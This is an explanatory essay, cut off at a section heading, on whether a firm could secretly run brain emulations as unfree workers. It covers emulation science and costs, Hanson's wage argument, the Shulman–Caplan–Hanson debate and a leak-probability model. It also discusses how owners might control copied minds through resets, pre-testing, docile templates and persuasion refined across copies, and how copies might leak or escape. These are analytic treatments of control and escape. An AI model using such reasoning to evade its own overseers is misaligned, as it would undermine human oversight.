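# Copied minds as unfree workers: whether an owner could hide them, control them and profit from them, and what would be wrong with it

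## What a brain emulation is and how the question arose

A brain emulation is a computer model of one particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has made one. By late 2025 researchers had reproduced only a few behaviours of worms, young fish and flies. Economists and philosophers have taken up the idea because such a model would be a file, and whoever held the file could copy the worker in it. A firm might then run a large workforce that outsiders did not know about and that could not leave. Whether a firm could do this, and what would be wrong with it, depends a good deal on what an emulation is and what it would cost to make and run.

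The usual definition of a brain emulation comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap that grew out of a 2007 Oxford workshop. It distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outward results, from an emulation, which matches them by running the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model would write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

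Sandberg and Bostrom also define grades of success for emulation. An "individual" emulation resembles its original (the person whose brain was the source) more than it resembles anyone else, and keeps most of that person's memories and skills. At a further grade, it can fill a human job. They list two more grades, one for an emulation that has experiences and one for an emulation that is the same person as the original, but set both aside as too hard to test. An owner who wants profit needs only an emulation that can do a job. A firm could have one without anybody knowing whether it has experiences, though much of the moral question depends on that.

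### From a brain to a file

Emulating a brain means scanning it, turning the scan into a model and running the model. With current methods, the original would not survive the scanning. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, and the 2007 workshop settled on a scanning resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Harmless scanners such as functional MRI cannot pick out single neurons. Microscopes can do so in a living animal, but scattered light limits them to roughly the top millimetre of a mouse's brain. So anatomists work on dead tissue. They fix the brain with chemicals, remove it, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Unless someone invents a gentler method, the first human scans will be done the same way, and no original will be left to compare with the emulation or to object to its use.

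A scan of this kind records which neurons connect to which and how large the connections are. Is that enough to carry a person's memories? *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) put a version of this question to people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival. Of the 21 who chose a standard answer, 17 agreed that long-term memory lies mainly in connections and their strengths rather than in finer molecular detail. This is a small group with a stake in the answer, and many of the 17 agreed without much confidence. The same group thought emulation was the method of revival most likely to arrive first, though they disagreed about whether it would revive anybody.

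In the second part, software traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions between neurons), sorts the cells into types and estimates how each one responds to its inputs. In the third part, a program runs the resulting model. It updates the state of every component many times a second and feeds in signals from a simulated body in simulated surroundings.

Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that emulating a brain would not require understanding how it thinks. A complete database of its parts, plus the local rules by which they change, would be enough. On this view, a firm could own a working emulation of an accountant without knowing how it adds up a column of figures, and would have no obvious way to edit its opinions. The hypothesis depends on scale separation, the assumption that details below some level average out and can be omitted from the model. They accept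 that emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

### One accountant, a thousand copies

Suppose a firm scans an accountant once. The scan kills her, and the firm keeps the resulting emulation as a template from which it makes every working copy. It starts a thousand copies and gives each one a different client's books. All of them recall the same childhood and the same walk to the clinic, but by lunchtime each has had a different morning. (Words like "recall" describe here what a copy does; whether it feels anything is a separate question.) Even copies in identical surroundings would diverge, because noise and chaotic dynamics in a brain magnify small differences. Sandberg and Bostrom require only that an emulation stay within the range of what the original might have done.

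The owner, meaning whoever controls the hardware and the files, can do several things with these copies that no employer can do with staff. It can pause a copy, save its state and restart it from that state later. When the tax rules change, one copy can study them for a month, and the owner can then save it and start a thousand trained accountants from that state while paying for only one course. Given enough computing power, the owner can also run a copy faster than a biological human thinks. At ten times the speed, a fifty-hour working week takes five hours. The owner can start a short-lived copy to work on a single ledger for an afternoon and then delete it. If a copy tires or begins to ask about leaving, the owner can reset it by ending that copy and starting a fresh one from an earlier saved state, with no memory of anything that happened after the save.

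### How much computing a copy needs

All of these powers require computing power, and how much depends on the level of detail at which scale separation holds. For each possible level, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how many quantities the model must track, how much memory those take up, and how many FLOPS (arithmetic operations per second) are needed to update them in real time. They then extended the hardware trends of their day to estimate the year in which a million dollars would buy that much processing. The two dates in each row below come from supercomputer trends and from the slower trend in ordinary computers.

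| Level of detail | Memory (terabytes) | Processing (FLOPS) | Year a million dollars suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 | 2008 or 2023 |
| Individual neurons that fire | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019 or 2042 |
| Electrical state of each part of each neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033 or 2068 |
| The same, plus concentrations of small molecules | 10^6 | 10^25 | 2044 or 2087 |
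| The same, plus proteins and the states of their complexes | 10^8 | 10^27 | 2052 or 2100 |
| Every molecule | 3.1 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 2111 or 2201 |

The figure in the fourth row, for example, comes from dividing the brain into 10^16 compartments with 100 chemical concentrations in each, which makes 10^18 quantities. At 1,000 operations per quantity per step and 10,000 steps a second, the total is 10^25 operations a second.

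In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought the necessary level of detail was in the second, third or fourth row. Two thought less detail might be enough, and two thought early emulations might need protein-level detail. The processing requirements in the favoured rows differ by a factor of ten million. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* shows an even wider spread of opinion about the brain, with estimates from 10^12 to 10^28. The dates assume that hardware keeps improving at its historical pace, and they are less reliable than the sizes.

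Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a project with a billion dollars to spend would get the processing it needs 11 to 19 years before a project with a million. The first emulation would therefore probably belong to a very large organisation and be far too expensive to run by the thousand. The scan also needs far more storage than the copy: Zanichelli and colleagues put the raw images of a human brain at 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes, against 10,000 terabytes for an emulation in the third row. The owner pays for the scan once, and each further copy of an accountant then costs only the hardware and electricity to run it, which is its subsistence cost.

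### Where emulation stood in 2025

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately. For a human brain, they expected the main constraints to be computing power and money for large scanning facilities. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues describe a shortage of data as the bottleneck. Researchers have run models approaching the human brain in size on large clusters of graphics processors, using much simplified neurons, but they lack the data to put into these models.

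The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists have had a wiring diagram of them since 1986. The most integrated model of the worm, BAAIWorm, published by Zhao and colleagues in 2024, covers 136 of those neurons and places them in a simulated body in simulated fluid. It reproduces the worm's zigzag course towards a chemical, but not yet its other behaviours. No model of the worm includes neuropeptides, the signalling molecules that carry many messages outside the synapses. This omission matters because when experimenters stimulated neurons one at a time, signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict.

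Work on the fruit fly has gone better. Researchers have used automated tracing software to map its whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a running model of more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They adjusted a single number, the overall strength of a synapse, to fit what was already known about how flies respond to sugar. The model then agreed with experiment in 91% of 164 predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming. Philip Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 report. The result supports the view that structure alone can predict much of what a brain does, but it concerns two well-studied circuits, and the model's neurons are all silent until someone stimulates them. Other groups have built simulated flies that walk and fly convincingly, but in the best of these an artificial network trained for the purpose does the steering, rather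 than the fly's own wiring.

The larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons. Its brain is transparent, so researchers can film the activity of most of these neurons at once, but only about once a second, which is far too slow to catch individual signals. Several teams have imaged the wiring, but the reconstruction was still being checked in 2025. Liu and colleagues used a simplified network to reproduce one reflex, first in a simulated larva and then in a robot, both of which hold their position in moving water by sight.

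Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammal brains. The largest piece of mouse brain with densely mapped wiring is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain. Recordings reach roughly a million of the mouse's 70 million neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way to record all of them. The largest comparable human sample is also a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. It contains about 16,000 identified cells, including 104 neurons that people had fully verified.

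Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing models on ten dimensions, and no model of any animal scored highly on all of them. For copied workers, the most important unsolved problem is how to infer what a neuron does from what it looks like. In a worm or a fish, researchers can hope to record the living brain and then slice it. Nobody can record a whole human brain neuron by neuron before the scan destroys it. An emulation of a particular accountant would therefore depend on rules learned from other brains, most of them animal, and those rules would have to be accurate enough to reproduce her rather than a generic human being.

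### Why free copying would push wages down

Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, worked out how brain emulations would affect wages. His 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First* assumes that a working emulation exists and applies ordinary supply and demand.

Suppose clients pay $60 for an hour of accounting and a copy costs $2 an hour to run (invented figures). Whoever makes another copy gains $58 for every hour it works, so somebody makes one. The new copy finds work by charging a little less, or by taking on a job that was not worth doing at $60, and the price falls. At $40 another copy still brings in $38 an hour, so the copying continues until the price reaches $2. Human wages can stay far above subsistence for generations because a new accountant takes more than twenty years to raise and train. But the supply of emulated labour can grow as fast as factories can make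 computers, and if computers get cheaper, wages fall too.

Reluctant originals can do little to stop this. If ninety-nine accountants in a hundred refuse to let their copies work for $2 an hour, the hundredth can be copied enough times to supply the entire market. The argument doesn't depend on coercion, only on a few people who would rather have many copies on low pay than none. That makes forced labour harder to explain, since an owner who forces a copy to work must expect some advantage over a rival who hires a willing one.

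A copy on the lowest possible wage need not live in squalor either, and could have a pleasant office with a view. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations a second, which is less than a thousandth of the figure for the brain in even the second row of the table. But the copy could not afford idle time, because each hour of running costs as much as an hour of work brings in.

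The conclusion depends on competition. A single firm with the only emulations would stop copying well before the price fell to cost, as any monopolist would, and a legal cap on copies would have a similar effect. The conclusion also depends on a running cost that nobody knows. A copy that needs 10^25 operations a second might remain more expensive than a human accountant for decades after one that needs 10^18 had become cheap. Hanson's argument determines where the wage ends up relative to the cost of hardware, but predicting when it will fall below what people now earn requires neuroscience.

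### From an essay to a dispute

Hanson took part in the 2007 Oxford workshop, but it did not cover social and economic consequences, and the 2025 report leaves out ethics too. The discussion of what owners might do with emulations has taken place elsewhere, mostly among a few people who take the technology as given.

Much of the discussion dates from late 2008, when Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence, argued on a blog about whether an AI could improve itself so fast that one project would overtake the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson brought in emulation as a test case. Carl Shulman replied in a guest post that the leading project might keep its emulations private and put them to work itself. In a second post, on "evicting" emulations, he extended the wage argument. He argued that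 copies at subsistence have no savings, so as soon as a better template appears they can no longer pay for their hardware, and somebody has to switch them off. Yudkowsky doubted that fast and numerous minds with ordinary human drives would accept this. Hanson answered Shulman in "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap", and James Miller, an economist, contributed a post on "billion dollar bots".

Hanson expanded the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), where "em" is his word for an emulation. He describes an economy in which most workers are copies of a small number of exceptionally productive people. Many of these copies are short-lived and exist for one task. Bryan Caplan, a colleague in Hanson's department, criticized the book, in part because he thought humans who could own such workers would keep them as docile slaves.

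### Four claims

The arrangement that Shulman glimpsed and Caplan took for granted depends on four claims, and people often defend one and assume they have defended the rest. The first is that a firm can hide the workforce, which means obtaining a scan, running a data centre and selling the output without outsiders working out who is doing the work. The second is that the firm can control copies who think as well as their keepers, and stop them from escaping, sabotaging the work or getting word out. The third is that the arrangement is profitable, which means that unfree copies earn more for their owner than willing copies or ordinary software would, after the cost of guarding them. The fourth is that it can last through staff turnover, rival projects, changes in the law and changes in the copies themselves.

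Someone who gave each of the four claims a 70% chance and treated them as independent would give the whole arrangement a 24% chance. But the claims are not independent, since the truth of one can make another more or less likely. A larger workforce earns more but is harder to hide. Frequent resets make copies easier to control but erase what they have learned. Secrecy helps profit by keeping rivals out and prices up, but it also cuts the owner off from courts and police if something goes wrong. The moral questions do not depend on all four claims being true. If a copy can be wronged at all, an owner who held a single one for a week, at a loss, and was then found out would already have wronged it.

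## Whether a firm could keep emulated workers secret

In the first of the guest posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted, Shulman imagines a project that can run an emulation for less than it pays an engineer. It can then staff itself with copies of its best engineers, limited only by hardware. A government could give such a project a large share of the nation's server farms, but a private firm would have to find its own machines. Shulman thinks the firm would have to do this quietly, because a government that learned of a cheap way to make emulations would use national security laws to seize the technology.

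His firm earns money from customers who never meet the workers. Sped-up copies produce books, music and computer games, and a company bought by the project's backers sells these through a website without saying who made them. Copies could also provide live services remotely, and his example is a phone sex line run over the internet. The emulation files stay on the firm's own machines, so customers have no chance to steal them. In the comments Yudkowsky added that many software companies already keep their code private and sell only services or products.

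Shulman suggests that the project get more computing power by secretly approaching a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who have server time to offer. It could stay anonymous and prove its success by speed, for instance by returning a complex original text moments after the request. Then it would win them over with promises or arguments, or else blackmail or threaten them. Language models now produce such texts in seconds, so the demonstration would no longer prove anything. Seeking outside help also undermines the rest of the plan, because any executive who turned down the offer could report it to the government, and the copies would run on machines that belong to someone else.

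Shulman also gives a commercial reason for secrecy. While only one firm knows how to make cheap emulations, its research money goes much further than a rival's. It would lose that advantage by selling the technology, because nobody could count on the courts to protect the technology once it was sold. But Shulman doesn't think a private firm is likely to be running such a project. He calls it absurd to expect a government that understood the consequences to leave the firm alone, so the project would depend on the government not finding out.

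### What Hanson expected to leak

Hanson expected "fierce" competition and many leaks. News of even one very expensive success would bring enormous investment into the field. He couldn't imagine many different ways of emulating a brain, so he doubted that the leading project could be much more than a year ahead. He also doubted that it would hold back from selling emulations, since the revenue would be too tempting even if sales led to more leaks. Shulman replied that companies commonly keep technical secrets for at least a few months, and armies for much longer. Hanson answered that he had never denied this, and had claimed only that human projects leak to one another far more than early humans leaked to chimpanzees, so no project should expect a comparable lead.

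Yet in the same exchange Hanson predicted that cheap emulations would be almost impossible to suppress. He wrote that without draconian worldwide enforcement, a ban would produce a sprawling black market. In a later blog post, *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, he imagined emulations that cost $10 a year when the market wage is $100. He argued that people would then be tempted to copy ordinary emulations against their will into secret computers and torture them into working. He thought this might be very hard to detect "short of continually inspecting every physical object that might house a computer".

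Hanson can hold both views because they concern different secrets. Rivals can work out a method of emulation, and departing employees can take it with them. But a rival who knows everything about emulation could still be unaware that a thousand copies are running on a particular set of machines. Shulman's firm has to hide both the method and the copies, while a firm in Hanson's later world, where everybody knows that emulation works, has to hide only the copies.

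The later firm doesn't need a scan either, if it can steal an emulation file. An early firm does, and scanning leaves traces. Somebody has to build and staff a large microscopy facility, and the dead original probably has a family who know where she went. The family may have agreed to the scan without knowing that her emulation is working.

### Hardware and electricity

The roadmap's figure for a model of individual firing neurons is 10^18 operations a second. A mid-2020s data-centre chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second and draws about a kilowatt, including its share of the cooling. One copy at human speed would therefore need about 1,000 chips and a megawatt, even if the chips always ran at their peak. A hidden workforce of ten copies would need 10 megawatts, about as much as 8,000 American homes, and one of ten thousand would need 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large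 nuclear reactors. A copy that thinks ten times faster than a human would draw as much power as ten at human speed.

Even this figure is probably too low for present machines. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a simplified human-scale brain model that used 14,000 graphics processors, and they estimate that emulating a human brain would need close to the capacity of Colossus, xAI's very large computing cluster. If an emulation needs 10^22 operations a second, the roadmap's next estimate, a single copy would draw 10 gigawatts on the chips assumed here.

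If a firm used 10 megawatts, its electricity company and chip supplier would know that it was running a data centre, but data centres are common and neither company would see what programs it ran. If it used 10 gigawatts, the grid operator, the government and the press would ask what the power was for.

But no firm would run 10,000 copies at that price to make money. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, a megawatt costs $100 an hour, and the human accountant in the earlier example charged $60. Her copies become cheaper than she is only when hardware improves, and the same improvement makes them harder to detect. A copy that costs $2 an hour to run can draw at most 20 kilowatts, even if the whole $2 goes on electricity. Ten thousand such copies would draw at most 200 megawatts, which is as much as a big data centre but no longer significant on a national scale. At Hanson's $10 a year, each copy could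 draw at most about 11 watts, roughly what an LED bulb uses, and 10,000 copies would need no more power than about a hundred American homes.

This explains much of the difference between the picture of a giant secret project and Hanson's remark about inspecting every object. In the early years, a large workforce's electricity use would give it away, but few firms could afford such a workforce then. Later, if copies run on as little power as Hanson supposes, a government could not rely on electricity use to find them.

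### What customers and competitors would notice

Suppose the firm has fifty people on its payroll and 10,000 copies doing accounts. The tax authorities would see that its income was unusually large for its wage bill. Competitors would notice that it never turned down work and charged less than they could, and they would have good reason to find out how. Selling novels or games would reveal less, because few buyers ask how many people made them, but a steady supply of extraordinary ones from an unknown studio would bring requests for interviews. A firm today could say that ordinary software did the work. Many more people would believe that now than in 2008, but a competitor who had tried the same software and found it couldn't do the job might not.

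People might also recognise the copies. An emulation good enough to replace a particular accountant has her turns of phrase, her jokes and her mistaken belief about some obscure deduction, and so do the thousand other copies of her. Two clients who compared their letters might conclude that they had the same accountant, and then wonder how one person could do so much work. A former colleague might recognise her, and her sister almost certainly would.

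Live work carries the greatest risk of exposure. The firm can check a finished ledger before the client sees it, but a copy on the telephone is speaking to a stranger and could reveal the secret in one sentence. Someone would have to listen and be ready to cut the line. The listener would be either a member of staff, who would then know what the firm is doing, or another copy, whom the firm would also have to keep quiet. Shulman recommended telephone work because it carried so little risk that anyone would steal the emulation software, but such work does not stop an emulation from telling the caller what it is.

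### How quickly insiders talk

The human staff are easier to reason about, because there is at least a model of how fast secrets get out. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show how implausible it is that hundreds of thousands of people could be faking the moon landings or climate change. For a secret with a constant number of insiders, his formula is:

chance of exposure after t years = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

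Here N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is the chance that a given one of them reveals it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. Each person keeps quiet for the year with probability 1 − p, and all of them do with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that somebody leaks is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as a steady yearly rate of leaks that expose the secret, and the exponential converts that rate into the chance that at least one has happened by year t.

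The difficulty is finding p. Grimes took three secrets that insiders had exposed. He assumed that by the time each one came out, its chance of exposure had reached at least one half, and solved for p:

- PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, lasted about six years before the contractor Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013. With all 30,000 of the agency's staff counted as insiders, p is 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about four in a million.
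- In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. Taking 6,700 staff and 25 years, p is 4.20 × 10⁻⁶.
- At the Federal Bureau of Investigation's forensic laboratory, examiners gave misleading evidence about hair samples. With 500 staff and six years, p is 2.45 × 10⁻⁴, sixty times the PRISM figure.

Grimes used the lowest value in his main results to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. The table applies both his lowest and highest values to a firm with emulated workers. It includes a row for 5,000 insiders because Shulman thought a billion-dollar emulation project might employ thousands of researchers.

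| People who know | Exposed within ten years, lowest p | Exposed within ten years, highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 89% |
| 5,000 | 18% | 99.9% |

On either figure, a firm with fifty insiders has a fair chance of keeping the secret for a decade, but the chances of a firm with a thousand depend heavily on which p is right. Shulman's project needs less than a decade, because it only has to stay hidden until it is far ahead. Over a single year, a thousand insiders give a 0.4% chance of exposure on the lowest p and 20% on the highest. A firm that wants to profit from its copies indefinitely has a harder task. Grimes calculates that, even on the lowest p, a secret can have at most 251 insiders to keep its chance of exposure below 5% over fifty years.

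### How far to trust the model

Three days after the paper appeared, a reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, that the formula fails when the number of insiders changes. In some of Grimes's curves, the chance that a secret had already come out fell as conspirators died, which the commenter compared to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes's *Correction* (2016), published on 1 March, replaces the single yearly rate with a sum over the changing rate. The formula for a constant number of insiders and the paper's main results still stand.

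The correction matters for a firm because people who leave still know the secret. If fifty jobs involve the secret and ten of the people in them leave and are replaced each year, 150 people will know it after ten years. At the highest value of p, the chance of exposure over the decade is about 21%, compared with 11% if nobody had left.

Other commenters saw little value in the rest of the paper once the faulty part was removed. Martin Robbins objected that three cases could not give a general value of p when the value from one was more than fifty times the others. The economist Richard Tol thought three observations were too few to support any conclusion. Chris Bauch, the editor who handled the paper, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the most cautious one. Five years later, in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy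 theories*, Grimes (2021) applied the corrected model to the pandemic but used the same best-case p from the earlier paper.

Robbins and Tol are right about p, and its errors run in both directions. Grimes counted every employee of the National Security Agency as an insider to PRISM. If only 1,000 of them knew, p is thirty times higher. But his sample of three includes only secrets that were exposed, so the true figure for secrets in general may be lower. Grimes acknowledges both problems. He also leaves out discovery from outside, so electricity bills and curious competitors would add to the risk of exposure. The table is useful for comparing a small staff with a large one, but not as a forecast for any actual firm.

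The cases also show why a single p is too simple. Shulman's example of a secret that held is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Counterintelligence had more success keeping the project's work from Nazi Germany than from the Soviet Union, which he attributes to many of the nuclear scientists supporting Communism. What leaked depended on whom the insiders were willing to help. A single contractor exposed PRISM, and Tuskegee was exposed by Peter Buxtun, a health service employee who objected to what was being done to the patients. An engineer who comes to believe that the copies in the data centre are people would have a similar reason to speak, and working with them every day might well convince him.

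But speaking up doesn't expose anything unless the insider reaches somebody who will act. Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about the forensic laboratory for about five years before the scandal became public.

### The copies are insiders too

Grimes assumes that the people in on a secret are mostly committed to keeping it. That may be true of a firm's staff, who could lose their salaries and perhaps be prosecuted if it came out. It fits unfree copies poorly, because they know more about the arrangement than most of the staff do and exposure might be their only way out. Grimes's figure for Tuskegee counts the officials and leaves out the patients. The copies are the equivalent of those patients, but they do the firm's work and, in some jobs, talk to its customers.

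If 10,000 copies were each as discreet as the average official in Grimes's most favourable case, the chance of exposure within ten years would be 33%. At his highest value of p, exposure would be almost certain. The copies would have a stronger motive to reveal the secret than anyone from whom he estimated these rates. A copy running at ten times human speed would also have ten years to look for an opportunity in each calendar year.

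Shulman answered that a project would choose people to copy for their loyalty, perhaps from the chief executive's friends and family or from people who share an ideology. Hanson replied that a firm seeking profit would choose people for their sanity and earning power, and that such people are unlikely to be "pathologically loyal". He pointed out that even twins fight. Hanson's argument seems stronger for a workforce of accountants, because the firm wants the best accountant it can get, and she may have no attachment to the owner.

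The arithmetic overstates the copies' independence by treating 10,000 copies as 10,000 unrelated people. They are all copies of one person and differ only in what they have experienced since being copied. If that person would keep quiet under the owner's conditions, extra copies add much less risk than the formula implies. If she would talk, a very large number of copies will be looking for a way to do it, and only one has to find it. The owner's risk therefore depends heavily on that person's character and how much it changes with experience.

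A copy also can't walk out of the building with documents or meet a journalist, as Snowden and Buxtun could. It can communicate only through channels that the owner leaves open, and someone has to believe its message. In Shulman's scenario, where the public doesn't yet know that anyone can emulate a brain, a client who found a plea for help in the margin of a ledger would probably take it for a joke. Once the public knows, the same note would be a plausible report of a crime. If the copy added something that only the accountant and her sister knew, the sister would have good reason to go to the police.

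## How an owner could control a copied mind, and where control fails

A copy trying to get a message out has to get past an owner who chose whom to scan, supplies everything the copy sees and hears, and can stop, test, inspect or erase it at any moment. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), written after his guest posts, Shulman described how an owner might combine such powers. Every copy started from one saved state begins with the same motives and loyalties, so the owner can learn what all of them are like by putting some through psychological tests and staged situations and watching the software as it runs. The copies then work for a limited time, and the owner resets them to the tested state before experience can change their values. Shulman thinks a government could staff a whole army or civil service this way, with billions of copies that share one set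 of values.

Shulman's copies agree to all this. He writes about what he calls a superorganism, a group of related emulations who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He mentions only briefly that self-concerned individuals "would prefer to escape". A firm with unfree copies would be using his methods on those individuals. A willing copy wants the tests to succeed and would report any change it noticed in its own values, but an unwilling copy has reason to pass the tests whatever it thinks, to hide any change, and to act before the reset. A reset also would not remove the wish to leave if the saved copy already had it.

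### Who would accept deletion

Shulman offers several reasons why a person might accept deletion. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity (overlapping chains of memory, intention and character) rather than remaining the same individual. Someone who agrees could regard deletion followed by a restart from last night's save as no worse than waking up with no memory of a night's drinking. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third thought a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an exact duplicate elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought the person would die. Shulman points out that the question was about one person's later continuation, not about copies that exist side by side.

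Other people might give up their lives for something they value. A soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, might approve of replacing one emulation with another that would do more good. Even someone who cares only about her own future selves has a reason to make them care about each other. If A expects to become both B and C and cares equally about both, things go better by A's standards if B and C care equally about one another.

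These attitudes are less useful to an owner than they look. The soldier would not do for an accounting firm what she would do for her country. A copy that accepts Parfit's view may no longer fear deletion, but the view gives it no reason to obey and makes the threat of deletion less effective.

### Choosing whom to scan

Shulman expects the best candidates for scanning to combine productivity with suitable values and suitable views about identity. Hanson sees a limit on the owner's choice. The first scans will kill the people scanned, so he argues in *Caplan Debate Status*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that either those people expect decent treatment for their emulations or someone kills them against their will. This leaves out fraud. A firm can promise decent treatment and break the promise once the person exists only as a file. A volunteer might also believe that emulations have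 no feelings, sell her scan to provide for her children, and not care what the firm does with it. Her copy would wake up with the same belief, but its own experience would give it a strong reason to reconsider.

Caplan thinks owners would select for obedience. In Hanson's book, the few people whose copies do most of the work are as exceptional as billionaires and Olympic champions. In his first review of the book (Econlib, 2016), Caplan asked why owners wouldn't instead copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who have little personal life and never complain.

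The following month Caplan set out the argument in five steps. Most people would not regard emulations as human, so the law wouldn't either. Owners could therefore follow self-interest in deciding which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies wake up in. The only selfish reason not to enslave a worker is poor information about what the worker can do. With copies, an owner can get that information by giving a few dozen of them life-or-death incentives and seeing what they achieve, and can then demand as much from all the others. Finally, control would last, because kindness would cost more as the emulation economy grew, and copies bred for docility like farm animals would not organise a rebellion. Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious, so he is happy with this outcome.

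In a later Econlib post, he explained that docile workers are more profitable because the owner doesn't have to spend resources on frightening them into compliance. Slave owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers" for the same reason, and he sees emulation as a quicker way to get the same result. In *Hanson's Predictions*, on his blog Bet On It, he wrote that such copies would identify with their owners' interests, form no groups of their own, and be upset mainly by doing a bad job.

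### What docility costs

Hanson accepted that emulations might be somewhat more submissive than workers today. In *Caplan on Age of Em* he pointed out that human workers have already varied a great deal while remaining recognisably human. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week, and employees in rich countries now tolerate being ranked more openly than most foragers or farmers would have.

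He then looked for docility in personality research, which usually describes people by five broad traits. In *The Future of Slavery* he reports that psychologists treat docility as part of passivity, along with being submissive, dependent and pliant. Passive people tend above all to be neurotic, meaning prone to anxiety and low moods. They also tend to be more agreeable and less open to new ideas. Agreeable people are generally more productive, but neurotic people are less productive in most jobs, and the effect of openness depends on the job. An owner who chose the most passive accountant would therefore, on average, get one who was more anxious and did worse work.

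Hanson also argued in *My Caplan Turing Test* that docility would matter that much only if rebellions were frequent and expensive, in which case unfree workers would be at a large disadvantage to free ones anyway. He thought docile workers would be unsuited to most of the jobs an owner would most want done, such as those that call for creativity, initiative or persuading other people.

The personality research is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is about averages. A firm that hires ten thousand human accountants has to accept roughly average people, but an owner of emulations needs only one good template. Suppose the owner wants someone in the top 1% for both skill and docility. If the two traits were unrelated, a million accountants would include about a hundred such people. If the traits followed bell curves with a correlation of −0.3 (an invented figure), there would still be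 five or six. Hanson's own survey of the history also gives Caplan some support. Hanson found no data on docility in the slave prices of the American South, but buyers did pay more for a guarantee that a slave would not run away.

The owner would still give up some skill to get docility, because the best accountant among those five or six is probably worse than the best in the whole million. In a competitive market a rival would copy the better accountant, but a firm with little competition could manage with the less skilled one.

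Finding the right person is harder. The owner has to judge her before the scan, while she is free. She may never argue with her manager because she has a salary, a home and her evenings to herself. No personality questionnaire measures how obliging she would be on learning that she has died, that the firm owns her, and that it plans to delete her at six o'clock. The firm could scan several candidates and test their copies, but the scans would kill the candidates it rejected as well as the one it chose. And someone who goes along with whoever is in the room may also tell a client who she is if asked firmly, or join another copy's plan against the owner.

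### What a copy can work out

The owner controls everything a copy perceives and can tell each copy that this is the first morning after the scan, that the firm keeps its promises and that its family sends their love. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects emulations to spend time in simulations that they can't tell from reality while inside them.

But the accountant remembers walking to the clinic. If scanning always kills, anyone who remembers going in to be scanned and wakes up afterwards is an emulation, unless the scan never happened. The owner could tell her the scan was cancelled and send her home to a simulated family. Hanson thinks it would usually be far too expensive to fill a virtual world with active, intelligent characters. A convincing sister might need as much computing power as the accountant. A language model could play the sister with much less, but it probably wouldn't fool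 someone who grew up with the real one for long.

The work itself also gives the copy clues about its situation. Ledgers contain dates, prices and tax rules, and an accountant can't do the job without them. A copy running at a thousand times human speed would experience a wait of almost six weeks if a client took an hour to reply. The owner could pause it until the reply arrived, but the time stamps would still show the gap.

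A copy can also reason from how the business works. Suppose the firm has started a thousand copies from one saved state. A copy that remembers nothing after the save would have the same first morning whether it was the first or the five-hundredth, so it should think it very unlikely that it is the first. It could also infer that earlier copies probably thought of the obvious ways to escape, and that the firm is still in business. This might persuade it to give up, or to look for a less obvious way.

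### Pausing and deleting

An owner who can pause a copy can prevent most escapes and violence, but pausing the copy doesn't make it work. If one copy refuses a task, another started from the same saved state is likely to refuse it too, so the owner can't break a strike just by bringing in more copies from that state. The owner has to change the conditions or go back to an earlier state.

But copying also lets the owner put a request to a hundred copies in a hundred different ways, keep the one that worked, and use it on the next ten thousand. Shulman proposes experiments like this for training, with thousands or millions of copies, and suggests using the results to strengthen their motives as well. An unwilling copy would hear for the first time an argument that the owner had already tested on many copies of the same person. This is probably the owner's strongest power, because it requires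 neither a docile template nor any understanding of the brain.

The threat of deletion is weaker, because a copy that will be deleted at six o'clock whatever it does has only a few hours to lose. To strengthen the threat, the owner would have to let obedient copies keep running, but then it would give up routine deletion, which protects it against changes in the copies' values. The threat of pain works even on a copy that will soon be deleted, but whether it makes anyone work well is part of the question of profit.

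### Staged temptations

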